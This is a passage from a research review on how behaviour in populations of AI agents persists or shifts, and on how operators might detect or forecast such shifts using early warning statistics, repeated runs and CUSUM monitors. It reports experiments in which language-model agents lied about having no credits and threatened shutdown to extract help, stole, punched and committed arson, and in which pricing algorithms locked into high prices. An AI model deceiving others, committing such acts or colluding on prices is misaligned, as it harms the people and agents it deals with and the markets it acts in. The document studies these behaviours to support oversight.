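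High prices can carry over from one pricing algorithm to its successor through training data. A new algorithm trained on its predecessor's sales records may have few examples of low prices to learn from, and its rivals may still be charging high prices. An untrained entrant lowered prices in Lambin's simulations, but one trained on those records might not.

Memories can carry over more directly. Alisch and colleagues swapped two agents' memories and conversation records, then restarted the simulated world. Each agent behaved like the previous owner of its new memory from its next turn. In questionnaire tests on 20 pairs of agents, a memory transplant moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards the donor's personality. All 20 tests used the same strongly authoritarian donor personality and the same underlying model, so they don't show how a new model would respond to an old model's memory.

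Operators often give the next agent a summary instead of the full record. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much learning this loses in 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. One agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. For comparison, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each left a 300-character note for the next. By the end, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four lives.

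Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. When the writers could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest, at least for the stronger models. The change of agent did not cause the loss, since a chain that passed on the full record did as well as the single agent.

A convention such as "use M" fits easily in a note. Evidence that the convention works badly may take several generations to gather, and Liu's results suggest that much of it would disappear in that time. Replacing agents frequently and passing on short summaries could therefore preserve a bad convention while erasing the reasons to abandon it. No experiment has tested this directly.

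### Cooperation across ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) built an early model of repeated deployment in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents start with 10 units of a resource each. In every round, half of them can give some of their units to a partner, who receives twice the amount given. No two agents meet more than once, so giving benefits the donor only if other agents reward generosity. Donors can see what the recipient gave in the previous round and part of the chain of donations before that.

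After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own and join the survivors. This process continues for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes compare each change of generation to users switching agents, or to developers updating the models or prompts of agents that perform badly. If a generation lasted five months, the experiment would represent about four years.

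Cooperation grew in populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents but declined slightly in populations of GPT-4o agents. In several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations, cooperation rose for a while and then fell sharply, so an early rise did not guarantee a lasting norm.

Even the Claude populations cooperated in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity to cooperate. Five runs are too few to establish this, because the three cooperative runs would have the three highest starting values one time in ten by chance.

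The experiment also doesn't show why behaviour changed. Generous agents may have survived more often, or each new agent may have rewritten the inherited advice to be more generous. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for the second possibility. Its 20 agents solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives first. When an agent went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced it. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and the underlying model stayed the same.

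In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for each token of output, it fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. When the experimenters replaced agents at random, accuracy still drifted from 38% to 67%, though this change was not statistically significant. Rewording alone can't explain the fall in the second market, but the drift suggests it could explain up to half of the improvement in the first.

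These populations could learn only through replacement, and they learned quickly. The first market replaced about 18 agents in total, fewer than its population, and the second replaced about 50. An operator can't assume that frequent replacement keeps a population at its starting point, because if the survivors shape the newcomers, each replacement may move the population towards a regime that nobody chose.

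### A village with changing goals

The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, is an example of continual change outside a controlled experiment. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) describes how it grew from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight hours a day. The agents share a group chat and pursue goals such as running online shops or reducing global poverty, each for one to three weeks. If an agent acted once a minute, eight hours a day, it would take between 3,360 and 10,080 actions before the goal changed. That is plenty for agreeing on a name for something, but far too few for a process that needs 50,000 steps.

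Each agent keeps a memory file, which it updates after every 40 actions and condenses when it gets too long. It therefore often summarises its own summaries, the practice that caused most of the loss in Liu's experiment. Kozobarich reports that a conclusion such as "that issue has been resolved" can stay in the file after the doubts about it have dropped out, and that other agents may then build on it.

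Lessons spread less well. The agents write onboarding guides but don't direct newcomers to them, and they later rediscover what the guides contain. They can search the Village's history but don't routinely draw on it. This suggests that storing a record is not enough for a population to learn from it. It's impossible to tell from the Village how long any pattern would last under constant conditions, because the goals change every few weeks and the membership has also changed.

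## Whether statistical warning signals appear before a shift

An operator who can't wait for a population to settle might want a warning before its behaviour changes. Ecologists and climate scientists look for warnings in the small fluctuations of systems that otherwise seem steady. The sign they have studied most is *critical slowing down*, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances when its stable state is about to disappear. It precedes some tipping points, but most mechanisms behind long transients give no reason to expect it.

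### Why recovery slows before a tipping point

Let x be a system's distance from its stable state. When x is small, a simple equation describes how it changes:

dx/dt = −r · x + σ · noise,

where r is the recovery rate and σ is the strength of the random disturbances. After a single disturbance, x shrinks in proportion to e^(−rt). If disturbances keep arriving, the fluctuations have

autocorrelation over a lag t = e^(−rt), and variance = σ² / (2r).

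*Autocorrelation* is the correlation between the system's state at one time and its state a fixed time later. If the recovery rate r falls from 1 to 0.1 per round, the autocorrelation over one round rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows tenfold. An analyst can measure both without knowing what is weakening the stable state.

In the ghost equation, dx/dt = e + x², the stable state has a recovery rate r of 2√|e| while e is negative. This rate is 1 when e is −0.25 and falls to zero at the threshold, where e is 0. Most of the change comes late. Halfway from −0.25 to the threshold, r is still 0.71 and the autocorrelation is only 0.49. By the time r has fallen to 0.1, the system is 99% of the way to the threshold.

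Whether AI agents would slow down in this way depends on how they choose. In the 2-1-0 coordination game, A becomes the better choice once more than a third of the population plays it. Suppose a very large population mostly plays B, its agents follow the logit rule, and their error rate slowly rises towards 4.3%, where the attractor near all-B vanishes. Linearising the equation for A's share gives a recovery rate of 0.84 per round at a 1% error rate and 0.24 at 4%. The autocorrelation over one round rises from 0.43 to 0.79, which is a warning signal of the shift.

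If agents make all errors equally often, no warning signal appears before the shift. As long as A's share stays below a third, each agent plays A with the same small probability however many others do. The recovery rate therefore stays at 1 for every error rate up to 33%, where the population abruptly moves to A. In *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) report a related argument by Hastings and Wysham that most examples of detectable slowing down come from models in which the forces on the system vary smoothly.

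Variance is a less reliable guide than autocorrelation. As the error rate rises from 1% to 4%, the variance of A's share in the logit population grows about 24-fold, but slower recovery accounts for a factor of only 3.5. The rest comes from the agents' extra errors, which would raise the variance even if no threshold were near.

### How an analyst looks for the signal

The analyst first removes slow trends and seasonal cycles, usually by fitting a smooth curve and subtracting it, because a steadily rising series has high autocorrelation even when no shift is approaching. A curve that follows the data too closely also removes the fluctuations, and one that is too stiff leaves part of the trend behind.

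The next step is to calculate autocorrelation and variance in a window that moves along the series. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) gives 30 to 50 observations as the minimum for each window. Even with 50, an estimate of autocorrelation will typically be off by about 0.13 if the true value is 0.37, so the rise to 0.49 at the halfway point above would be hard to see.

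The observations must also be closer together than the system's recovery time. If r is 0.1 and the analyst samples every 50 rounds, the autocorrelation between successive samples is below 0.01, so the analyst can't detect the slowing down.

Finally, the analyst tests whether the window values rise over time, usually with *Kendall's τ*, which is the number of pairs of values that rise minus the number that fall, divided by the total number of pairs. For the values 0.40, 0.45, 0.43, 0.52 and 0.60, nine pairs rise and one falls, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Five values in random order would give a τ at least that high only about 4% of the time.

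That 4% is misleading if the windows overlap. Two windows of 50 observations that start one step apart share 49 of them, so their values are nearly equal and chance produces long runs in one direction. A better test simulates many series that have the same overall autocorrelation but no approaching threshold, and counts how often they reach the same τ. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add that many studies report only one combination of smoothing and window length, so readers cannot tell whether another choice would have removed the signal.

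### Where the signals have worked

Scheffer and colleagues argued in 2009 that the same warning signals should precede sudden transitions in very different systems. Experiments soon supported this. Dai and colleagues found that variance and autocorrelation rose as yeast populations approached the density below which they collapse. Veraart and colleagues disturbed cultures of cyanobacteria and found that they recovered more slowly as the tipping point approached. Carpenter and colleagues added predatory fish to a lake, left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison, and detected warning signals before the first lake's food web changed.

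Boettiger and colleagues count these experiments among the best demonstrations, but point out that the researchers chose systems in which they already had reason to expect the right kind of tipping point. The experiments show that the signals are real, but not how often an analyst would be right about an unfamiliar system.

Verbesselt and colleagues came closer to a real forecast in a satellite study of how quickly tropical vegetation recovered from droughts between 1982 and 2012. According to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, areas where recovery was slowing were more likely to later lose their vegetation permanently.

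Machine learning may extract more from the same data. In 2021, Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated time series, only some of which approached a transition. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report that the network beat single indicators on complex simulated data and on some real data. Researchers could train a similar classifier on simulated populations of language-model agents, which take little computation to produce from tables of choice probabilities. But a classifier can't find a signal that the data don't contain, and it may miss kinds of transition absent from its training set.

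Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes conclude that the signals can indicate a loss of stability but not when a shift will come or what will follow it. They recommend treating the signals as one input to a wider monitoring programme.

### False alarms and missed shifts

A recent study of honeybees shows that a warning signal can exist and still be useless. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analysed temperature records from ten hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy mite infestations and eventually collapsed, while treatment kept the other five nearly free of mites. Mathematical models of a colony predicted critical slowing down before a collapse, but in simulations of one model the signal became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days, and a single year of data gave no lasting signal.

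The researchers scored each indicator by its *AUC*, which is 1 if the indicator perfectly separates the hives that collapsed from those that survived and 0.5 if it does no better than guessing. Variance scored 0.32 with daily temperatures and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes. Autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38, and average temperature scored highest, at 0.57 and 0.66. With five hives in each group, chance alone typically moves an AUC by about 0.19, so none of these scores clearly differs from guessing.

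Proverbio and colleagues also chose the alarm threshold with the best trade-off for falling average temperature. With daily data, that alarm went off in all five hives that survived but in only three of the five that collapsed.

False alarms matter more when shifts are rare. Suppose an operator monitors 1,000 populations of agents, ten of which are about to shift, with a test that catches 80% of shifts and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other populations. The test will raise eight correct alarms and 99 false ones. It may still be worth using if checking an alarm takes little work and a missed shift would do serious harm.

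Studies of past shifts can make warning signals look more reliable than they are, as Boettiger and Hastings warned in 2012. Suppose 1,000 populations follow a poor convention with a constant error rate, and five escape it by chance. In each of those five, errors accumulated just before the escape, so variance and autocorrelation probably rise at the end of the record. An analyst who studied only these five would probably find a warning in each, although their stability had not changed. Boettiger and Hastings found it more reliable to fit two models to the data, one with deteriorating conditions and one with constant conditions, and compare the fits.

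Some systems slow down without shifting, because their stable state weakens and then recovers. Before a shift, others recover faster from small disturbances. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, describe this in systems whose basin of attraction gets narrower and steeper. Variance and autocorrelation then fall, even though a smaller push can carry the system out of the basin. An analyst who tests only for a rise in these measures would read this as growing stability.

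Shifts can also occur without a warning signal. In a model by Hastings and Wysham (2010), three species in a food chain migrate among six patches of habitat. A small increase in environmental randomness drives the top predator extinct, but neither the variance nor the skewness of any species' population changes as the threshold approaches. In another of their models, the populations switch between wild oscillations and regular cycles while every parameter stays constant.

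Whether warning signals appear can also depend on which variable is measured. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of young fish, adult fish and predators in which the signals appeared only in the number of young, and only when random disturbances affected the young alone. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several variables, the usual indicators may emerge only very close to the tipping point. A population of language-model agents has many variables, so the signals may not appear in the share of agents using each name, which is the easiest to count.

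Whole-population averages can fail to show a change that spreads from one place. In some models of dryland vegetation, a local change can spread across the whole landscape while each location is still far from its own tipping point. Agents arranged in a ring can change conventions in a similar way, starting from a single pair.

### Which transients could give a warning

Critical slowing down requires a stable state that gradually loses its stability. Francis, Abbott and colleagues point out in *Management implications of long transients in ecological systems* (2021) that methods that look for a critical threshold in outside conditions don't apply to a transient that ends by itself. Boettiger and colleagues likewise expect no slowing down before the end of a long transient or before a shift caused by chance.

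| What ends the pattern | Is slowing down expected? | What an observer might see instead |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual change in conditions | Yes, if agents respond smoothly | |
| Sudden change, such as a model update | No | Nothing beforehand |
| Passage through a ghost | Only before the stable state vanishes | Very slow drift |
| Departure from a saddle | No | A deviation that grows at a steady rate |
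| Slow variable | Yes, if it gradually weakens the fast balance | Change in the slow variable itself |
| Escape from a chaotic saddle | No | Nothing beforehand |
| Strongly coupled chaotic chain | No | Nothing beforehand |
| Random errors | No, while the error rate is constant | Failed escapes |

In a ghost, recovery is already so slow that it can't slow much further. In the earlier example with e at 0.000001, the rate at which small disturbances shrink or grow stays below 0.01 while x rounds to 0.00. Near a saddle, the deviation itself is the warning, but it may be visible only briefly. In the earlier 69-round example, observers who can't detect a deviation below 0.01 would see it only in the last 23 rounds.

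Warning signals are most likely to appear when a slow variable drives the shift, because it gradually changes the conditions for the fast part of the system. But weights that stay constant between updates change all at once. An update can make a convention unstable in one step, with no gradual loss of stability to observe beforehand.

The choices of Goll and colleagues' cooperating Q-learners faintly reflected their slow variable, the estimated value of defecting. By the earlier formula, the agent whose gap starts at 12.4 would defect about five times in the first half of the 1.8 million steps before cooperation collapses, and around 40 times in the first 99%. An observer who timed the defections could notice them becoming more frequent. This signal differs from critical slowing down, and an observer would have to know the learning rule to look for it.

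#### Mistaking a transient for a stable state

Francis and colleagues used a simulated invasion to show how a wrong diagnosis can lead to a poor choice of response. The state in which a native species is abundant and an invader is rare looks stable but is a saddle, and standard statistical methods misidentified it. In a model that assumed a stable state, four responses appeared about equally good, so a manager might choose the easiest, adding more of the native species. In the true model, that response worked much worse than any of the three that removed some invaders, because it didn't push the system back towards the saddle.

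Sometimes the data fit both a stable state and a long transient. At the Cedar Creek reserve in Minnesota, nitrogen pollution allowed two exotic grasses to replace a diverse native grassland. The exotics stayed dominant for decades after the pollution stopped and soil nitrogen returned to its original level. Either the exotic grassland is now stable, and the native plants will not return without help, or it is a saddle that the system is leaving very slowly. Francis and colleagues explore both possibilities with a model based on the site's ecology, and generally favour such models over statistics alone.

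### Methods aimed at the end of a transient

A few researchers have looked for signs that a transient is ending. *Analysis of long-term transients and detection of early warning signs* (Sadhu, 2021) studies a model of two predators that compete for the same prey, which reproduce much faster than the predators. The populations go through many tiny oscillations, then one very large swing, and repeat this irregularly for a long time before they settle into a small, regular cycle. The tiny oscillations look almost the same before a large swing as before the final settling, so a plot of the populations gives little warning of either.

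Sadhu found the difference by simplifying the equations near the point where the tiny oscillations occur. The simplified system has two fast variables, u and v, and a slow one, w. A boundary divides its states into two regions and determines what happens next. An observer records v each time u rises through zero. If the recorded value exceeds a threshold that depends on w, while w is above a certain limit, a large swing must follow. If it never exceeds the threshold, the system settles. In Sadhu's example, two runs had similar oscillations, but one crossed the threshold when w was about −0.58, above the limit of −0.73, and made another large swing. The other stayed below the threshold and settled.

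This forecast is precise, but it requires the system's equations, measurements of all three variables and an absence of noise. *Analysis of long transients and detection of early warning signals of extinction* (2022) applies a similar analysis to related predator-prey models in which a species can die out.

Heggerud and Hastings (2024), in *A model free method of predicting transient dynamics in anaerobic digestion*, tried to do without equations. In anaerobic digestion, one group of bacteria breaks down sugars into fatty acids and another turns the acids into biogas. The process typically goes through a transient before it reaches a steady state. Their method forecasts the next measurement from past occasions when the system was in a similar state. A past state at distance d from the current one gets the weight

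e^(−5d/d̄),

where d̄ is the average distance. A state at half the average distance therefore counts for 8% as much as an identical one, and a state at the average distance for less than 1%.

The size of the forecast errors then indicates whether the transient is over. The absolute error becomes small near the steady state. The error relative to the value being forecast tends to jump as the system leaves the transient, because past states no longer resemble what comes next. Heggerud and Hastings treat the transient as over when either change passes a chosen threshold.

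The test used 1,000 simulated series at each of ten noise levels. The estimated end times were accurate for a fairly wide range of thresholds when measurements were frequent, and less accurate when measurements were sparse. Using more past measurements did not reliably improve the estimates, because many of them came from periods when nothing was changing.

Heggerud and Hastings worked with four variables and no measurement error, and they give no rule for choosing the threshold. Their method also requires the analyst to know already that a transient exists. It detects the end of the transient roughly when it happens, not in advance, and in their study the end was the approach to a steady state. It is harder for an operator to tell whether a steady convention is about to break down.

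### Tests on AI agents

Tests of these signals on AI agents seem to be rare. The clearest example is *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a community of GPT-4o agents. Each day, the agents chose a workplace, exchanged messages and could share resources or attack one another. An agent that ran out of resources disappeared. The researchers prompted some agents to reject a particular value, such as benevolence, and compared how the communities fared.

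To measure stability, they started communities with between 3 and 33 agents and gave each agent a 50% chance of receiving the prompt. From the average daily change at each population size, they estimated two resting points: a stable large population and an unstable threshold below which communities tended to collapse. A small distance between the two means that a modest loss of agents can destroy the community. In an appendix, they then calculated the autocorrelation of population size from one day to the next. The last column applies the e^(−rt) formula to their results:

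| Value that agents were told to reject | Distance from threshold to stable population | Autocorrelation over one day | Implied recovery time, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 days |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 days |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 days |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 days |

The communities closest to their threshold had the highest autocorrelation, as the theory predicts. But both measures come from the same runs, so they are not independent evidence. The autocorrelation may also reflect growth instead of recovery. Zhang and colleagues subtracted an average from the population sizes but did not remove the trend, and a community that grows steadily from three agents has high autocorrelation whether or not it is near a threshold.

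The simple recovery formula also fits poorly in at least one case, when agents rejected tradition. The formula implies an autocorrelation of about 0.7 after eight days, but the measured value fell to around zero and turned negative within eight to ten days. The 23-day recovery time in the table is therefore doubtful.

The test compared one set of prompts with another, using only runs that avoided collapse, so it did not show whether autocorrelation predicts collapse. A predictive test would measure autocorrelation early in the runs of many communities with the same prompts and check whether it was higher in those that later collapsed. Zhang and colleagues had runs that collapsed and runs that did not, so this test would need little additional setup.

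Operators of AI agents can also measure recovery directly, which ecologists can rarely do. They can copy a population, change some agents' memories to favour a rival convention, and time how long the copy takes to return. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes note that such measurements depend less on the strength of the noise than variance does. In the logit example, half of a small disturbance would disappear within 0.8 rounds at a 1% error rate and within 2.9 rounds at 4%. A few dozen copies could be enough to detect this difference.

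Quick recovery from small disturbances would be good evidence that the population is not close to a tipping point of this kind, but the population could still shift by chance. For example, twenty agents with a constant error rate recover just as quickly shortly before they abandon a convention as they did when they first adopted it.

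## Whether early behaviour reveals the final regime

An operator could try to predict the outcome from a population's first few days instead of waiting for warning signals such as critical slowing down. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may be feasible. Groups of ten language-model agents ran simulated towns for 15 days, and the paper reports that each outcome was "essentially fixed" within the first week.

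### Five worlds with the same rules

Each simulated world had more than 40 places to visit and over 120 tools. The agents could send messages, write blogs and vote on laws, but also punch, steal and burn down buildings. Each agent had a role, such as scientist, explorer or conflict mediator, and kept a diary, a log of events and a record of its relationships. Agents lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, and every agent started with three.

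In each of four worlds, a different model ran all ten agents. The fifth world mixed the four models. All five worlds had the same rules, roles and starting resources.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | Stability |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | Shared hallucination |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 15 | Complexity |
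| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | Collapse |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 | Dysfunction |

The crimes are punches, thefts and arson attacks that succeeded. Grok's total comes from Fortune (2026) and Gemini's from Moneywise. "Shared hallucination" means that the Gemini agents kept up elaborate stories with no basis in the state of their world. The GPT-5-mini agents cast no votes. The Claude agents cast 332, 98% of them in favour, well above the 85% at which Akkil and colleagues suspect rubber-stamping.

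The worlds differed from the start. On the first day, the Claude agents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inaction. In the Grok world, an agent threw the first punch within hours, and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the day. Akkil and colleagues describe small early differences that grew over the following days, and conclude that it looks feasible to forecast the outcome from a short early record.

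The experiment can't show how often agents would turn to crime in ordinary use, because the prompts encouraged conflict. The conflict mediator's instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict". Every agent's prompt listed punching and intimidating others as ways to gain influence, though it also described violence as criminal.

### What the first week left open

Two of the five worlds had little left to forecast after a week, because the Grok population died out within four days and the GPT-5-mini agents stopped acting after about seven. The claim therefore depends on the other three worlds.

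Their daily records give it partial support. Akkil and colleagues had a language model check every logged action for rule-breaking. Its raw counts are too high, because it also flagged failed attempts and mere mentions of crimes, but they show when trouble occurred. The records cover 17 calendar dates. The third column below extends the average of the first seven days to the end of the record:

| World | Flags by day 7 | Straight-line forecast for day 17 | Actual flags by day 17 |
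|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Mixed | 127 | 308 | 600 |
| Gemini | 249 | 605 | 1,018 |

The three worlds ranked in the same order on day 7 as at the end, so the first week revealed which would have the most trouble. It was a poor guide to how much trouble there would be, since flags in the Gemini world came about twice as fast after the first week as during it.

The kind of misconduct also changed. The Claude world had no flags until day 10. Then some agents began telling others that they had no credits left and would shut down, although records showed they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such frauds, more than in any other world. In the mixed world, the crime count jumped by 162 on day 11 and almost stopped rising in the last two days. Two Gemini agents had committed 216 of that world's 237 crimes, so the slowdown may reflect their behaviour more than the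 group's.

The labels are poor outcomes to forecast. Akkil and colleagues assigned them by judgement after the runs. Their written criteria define a collapse as losing more than half the agents before the end, which fits the mixed and GPT-5-mini worlds as well as the Grok world. The criteria for "dysfunction" require an intact population, but every GPT-5-mini agent died.

#### A forecast has to beat the model's name

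Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times but published one representative run of each. They say the overall pattern was consistent across runs. If so, someone who knew only which model a world used could have predicted its outcome before the first day. Early behaviour adds information only if it distinguishes runs of the same model that end differently, and readers can't check this with one published run per configuration.

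In mixed populations, the model's name predicts an agent's behaviour less well. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in a world of only Grok agents, but in only 0.4% in the mixed world. The three Gemini agents in the mixed world ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%. One Claude agent there committed no violations until day 10, when it threatened an arsonist who had burned its home, and then stole from the arsonist twice.

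A fair test would use many mixed worlds. Researchers would develop a forecasting rule on some of them, apply it on day 7 to others, and compare the forecasts with what happened. One common measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that 80% of mixed worlds collapse. A forecaster who ignores all behaviour and always says 80% scores

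0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16.

Lower is better, so early behaviour is useful only if it brings the score below 0.16. *Emergence World* includes no test of this kind.

The follow-up experiment doesn't fill the gap. A second season began on 29 June 2026, according to Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), an interview with the then head of the company behind the project. The new season kept the ten roles but added Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models and unexpected "black swan" events. 杨 reports in *AI模拟实验现失控行为* that its seven worlds ran for 16 days and that the events included phishing attacks and false information. In one scenario, agents accepted a false claim without checking it and voted to kill another agent. These results show how populations respond to shocks. But a forecast made in the first week can't anticipate a shock that the experimenters introduce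 later, so the second season is not a repeat of the first.

### What a single run can reveal

Even a perfect record of one run may be too short to show whether the population has settled. Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015) proved a limit of this kind in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*. A *Markov chain* is a random process in which the next state's probability depends only on the current state. It is *reversible* if, in the long run, a recording would look statistically the same played backwards.

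The speed at which such a process forgets its starting point depends on its second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value, |λ₂|, as in the opinion model. The *relaxation time*, which is closely related to the mixing time, is

1 / (1 − |λ₂|).

Hsu and colleagues show that, without further knowledge of the process, no method can reliably estimate its relaxation time to within a constant factor until the run has visited each state, on average, about as many times as there are steps in the relaxation time. The run must therefore be at least as long as the relaxation time, and usually much longer.

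For example, suppose a population is either peaceful or in conflict, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching in each round. Then λ₂ is 0.9998 and the relaxation time is 5,000 rounds. About 95% of such populations will not switch in the first 500 rounds. Their records will look exactly like those of a population that can never switch, so no statistical technique can tell the two apart.

With only two states, a run of some tens of thousands of rounds would give a usable estimate, but the naming game has far too many joint states for this. The limit applies to an observer who knows only the run. Someone who also knows the agents' choice probabilities can calculate or simulate escape times without waiting for an escape.

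### Comparing runs from different starts

Several runs can reveal a problem that each run hides. In 1992 the statisticians Gelman and Rubin proposed a check for computer simulations that are supposed to forget where they began. The analyst starts several runs from very different states and asks whether they end up behaving alike. If each run has n measurements, W is the average variance within a run and V is the variance of the runs' averages, the check is

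R̂ = √( ((n − 1)/n · W + V) / W ).

A value close to 1 means that the runs differ from one another no more than each varies over time.

Suppose an experimenter measures the share of agents using the name M 100 times in each of four populations. The variance within each run is 0.002. Two populations started with nearly everyone using Q, and their average shares of M are 5% and 6%. The other two started with nearly everyone using M, and their averages are 94% and 95%. V is then about 0.264, and R̂ is 11.5. Each population looks steady, but its share of M still depends on its starting state.

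If all four populations had started near Q and averaged 4%, 5%, 5% and 6%, R̂ would be 1.01. The experimenter might conclude that they had settled permanently, although all four could be in the same metastable state. The starting points must therefore include the outcomes the operator fears, such as a population whose memories already contain a harmful convention.

A high R̂ is also harder to interpret for agents than for the simulations Gelman and Rubin had in mind, which have one long-run distribution. Populations of agents may have several attractors, and even runs from the same start can end differently, as Qian's did with different random seeds. Differences between runs may therefore be permanent, and R̂ can't distinguish these from differences that are slow to disappear.

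#### How many harmless runs are enough

If the true chance of a harmful outcome is p, the chance that n independent runs all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that is still compatible with the runs at 95% confidence:

| Runs without a harmful outcome | Highest chance of harm still compatible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If an operator sees no harm in 20 test runs and then deploys 100 such populations, about 14 of them could still turn harmful. Akkil and colleagues don't say how many times they ran the Claude world. If they ran it five times, the chance of a collapse could still be as high as 45%, even though none occurred.

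Extra runs can't fully replace longer ones. If a slow variable, such as a growing archive of memories, ends the regime on day 40, no number of 15-day runs will show it.

An operator could test directly whether an outcome is fixed by running copies of one population. The operator would save the full state on day 7, start 20 copies from it with fresh randomness and run each to day 15. If some copies collapsed and others did not, the outcome was still open on day 7. If all 20 ended alike, the chance of a different ending would be at most 14%. Repeating this from the states saved on days 1, 3 and 5 would show when the outcome became predictable. This works better than comparing separate runs of the same model because the copies share a history as well as the same agents. The operator would have to hold outside influences constant, since agents in *Emergence World* could read live news and search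 the internet.

### Detecting when a new pattern begins

An operator who can't forecast a regime may still be able to notice quickly that it has started. The standard tool for this is *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician Page introduced in 1954. It needs a description of normal behaviour and one of the behaviour to look for. Suppose that conflict normally breaks out in one round in five, and would break out in one in three under a harmful regime. The monitor then works as follows:

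1. After each round, it calculates how much better the new pattern explains what happened. A round with conflict scores ln((1/3)/(1/5)) = +0.51, and a round without scores ln((2/3)/(4/5)) = −0.18.
2. It adds the score to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, it resets the total to zero. Otherwise a long peaceful period would build up a large negative total and hide a later change.
4. If the total reaches a threshold, it raises an alarm.

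If the first five rounds bring peace, conflict, conflict, peace and conflict, the total goes from 0 to 0.51, 1.02, 0.84 and 1.35.

The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. A threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.21, guarantees at most one false alarm per 10,000 rounds on average. Once the harmful regime has begun, the average score per round is (1/3) × 0.51 − (2/3) × 0.18, or about 0.05. The unit is the *nat*, which measures evidence in natural logarithms. The alarm therefore comes after roughly

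9.21 / 0.05 = 184 rounds.

That is about three hours at one round a minute, but nearly eight days at one round an hour. Lorden showed in 1971 that when false alarms must be rare, no method can have a much shorter worst-case delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 46 rounds to the delay. This matters to an operator with many populations, because with 1,000 of them and the original threshold, there could be a false alarm somewhere every ten rounds.

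The calculation assumes that each round brings independent evidence, but this is often untrue of agents. The 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes, because an agent that told the same lie to five others produced five flags. A monitor that counted each flag separately would raise far too many alarms. An operator can correct for this by setting the threshold from simulated or past runs in which nothing went wrong.

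The choice of what to monitor matters just as much. Monitoring crimes would have raised no alarm in the Claude world, where the agents committed none. Monitoring deception could have, but the classifier's flags were unreliable. Of 28 deception flags in the mixed world, Akkil and colleagues could confirm 12 and had no way to check nine. The other seven were wrong, some because the classifier had treated true reports of theft or arson as lies.

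#### Why an alarm says nothing about permanence

CUSUM can detect that a regime has begun because behaviour differs before and after the change. But a long transient can look the same as a permanent regime until it ends, so the only evidence that the regime is permanent is that it hasn't ended yet.

This evidence builds up slowly. Suppose the alternative to a permanent regime is a memoryless one with an average lifetime of 10,000 rounds. Each further round without a change then adds 0.0001 nats in favour of permanence. At the threshold of 9.21, an observer would need about 92,000 rounds to conclude that the regime is permanent, compared with 184 to detect its onset. Even for 20-to-1 evidence, a much weaker standard, the observer would need 30,000 rounds. If the transient's average lifetime were ten times longer, both waits for evidence of permanence would also be ten times longer.

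### Proving lock-in before prices show it

An observer who can see inside the agents may be able to identify the final regime without waiting for them to reach it. In the November 2026 version of *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman give conditions under which an auditor could prove, while pricing algorithms are still trying different prices, that they will stay at a high one.

Their firms set prices by Q-learning and remember the prices of the previous period. They explore under the Boltzmann rule until a deadline. After that, each always charges the price it rates highest, though it continues to update its estimates. All firms will charge the high price for ever if two conditions hold for every firm at the deadline:

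- The firm rates the high price above every other price, both in the current situation and after a period in which everyone charged it.
- After such a period, the firm rates no other price above π/(1 − γ), where π is its profit at the shared high price and γ is its discount factor. This is what charging the high price for ever would be worth.

The second condition matters because each firm's estimate for the high price moves towards π/(1 − γ) as the firms keep charging it. If that estimate fell below the firm's estimate for another price along the way, the firm would switch. When both conditions hold, the firms never try another price, so they never correct their estimates of what undercutting would earn.

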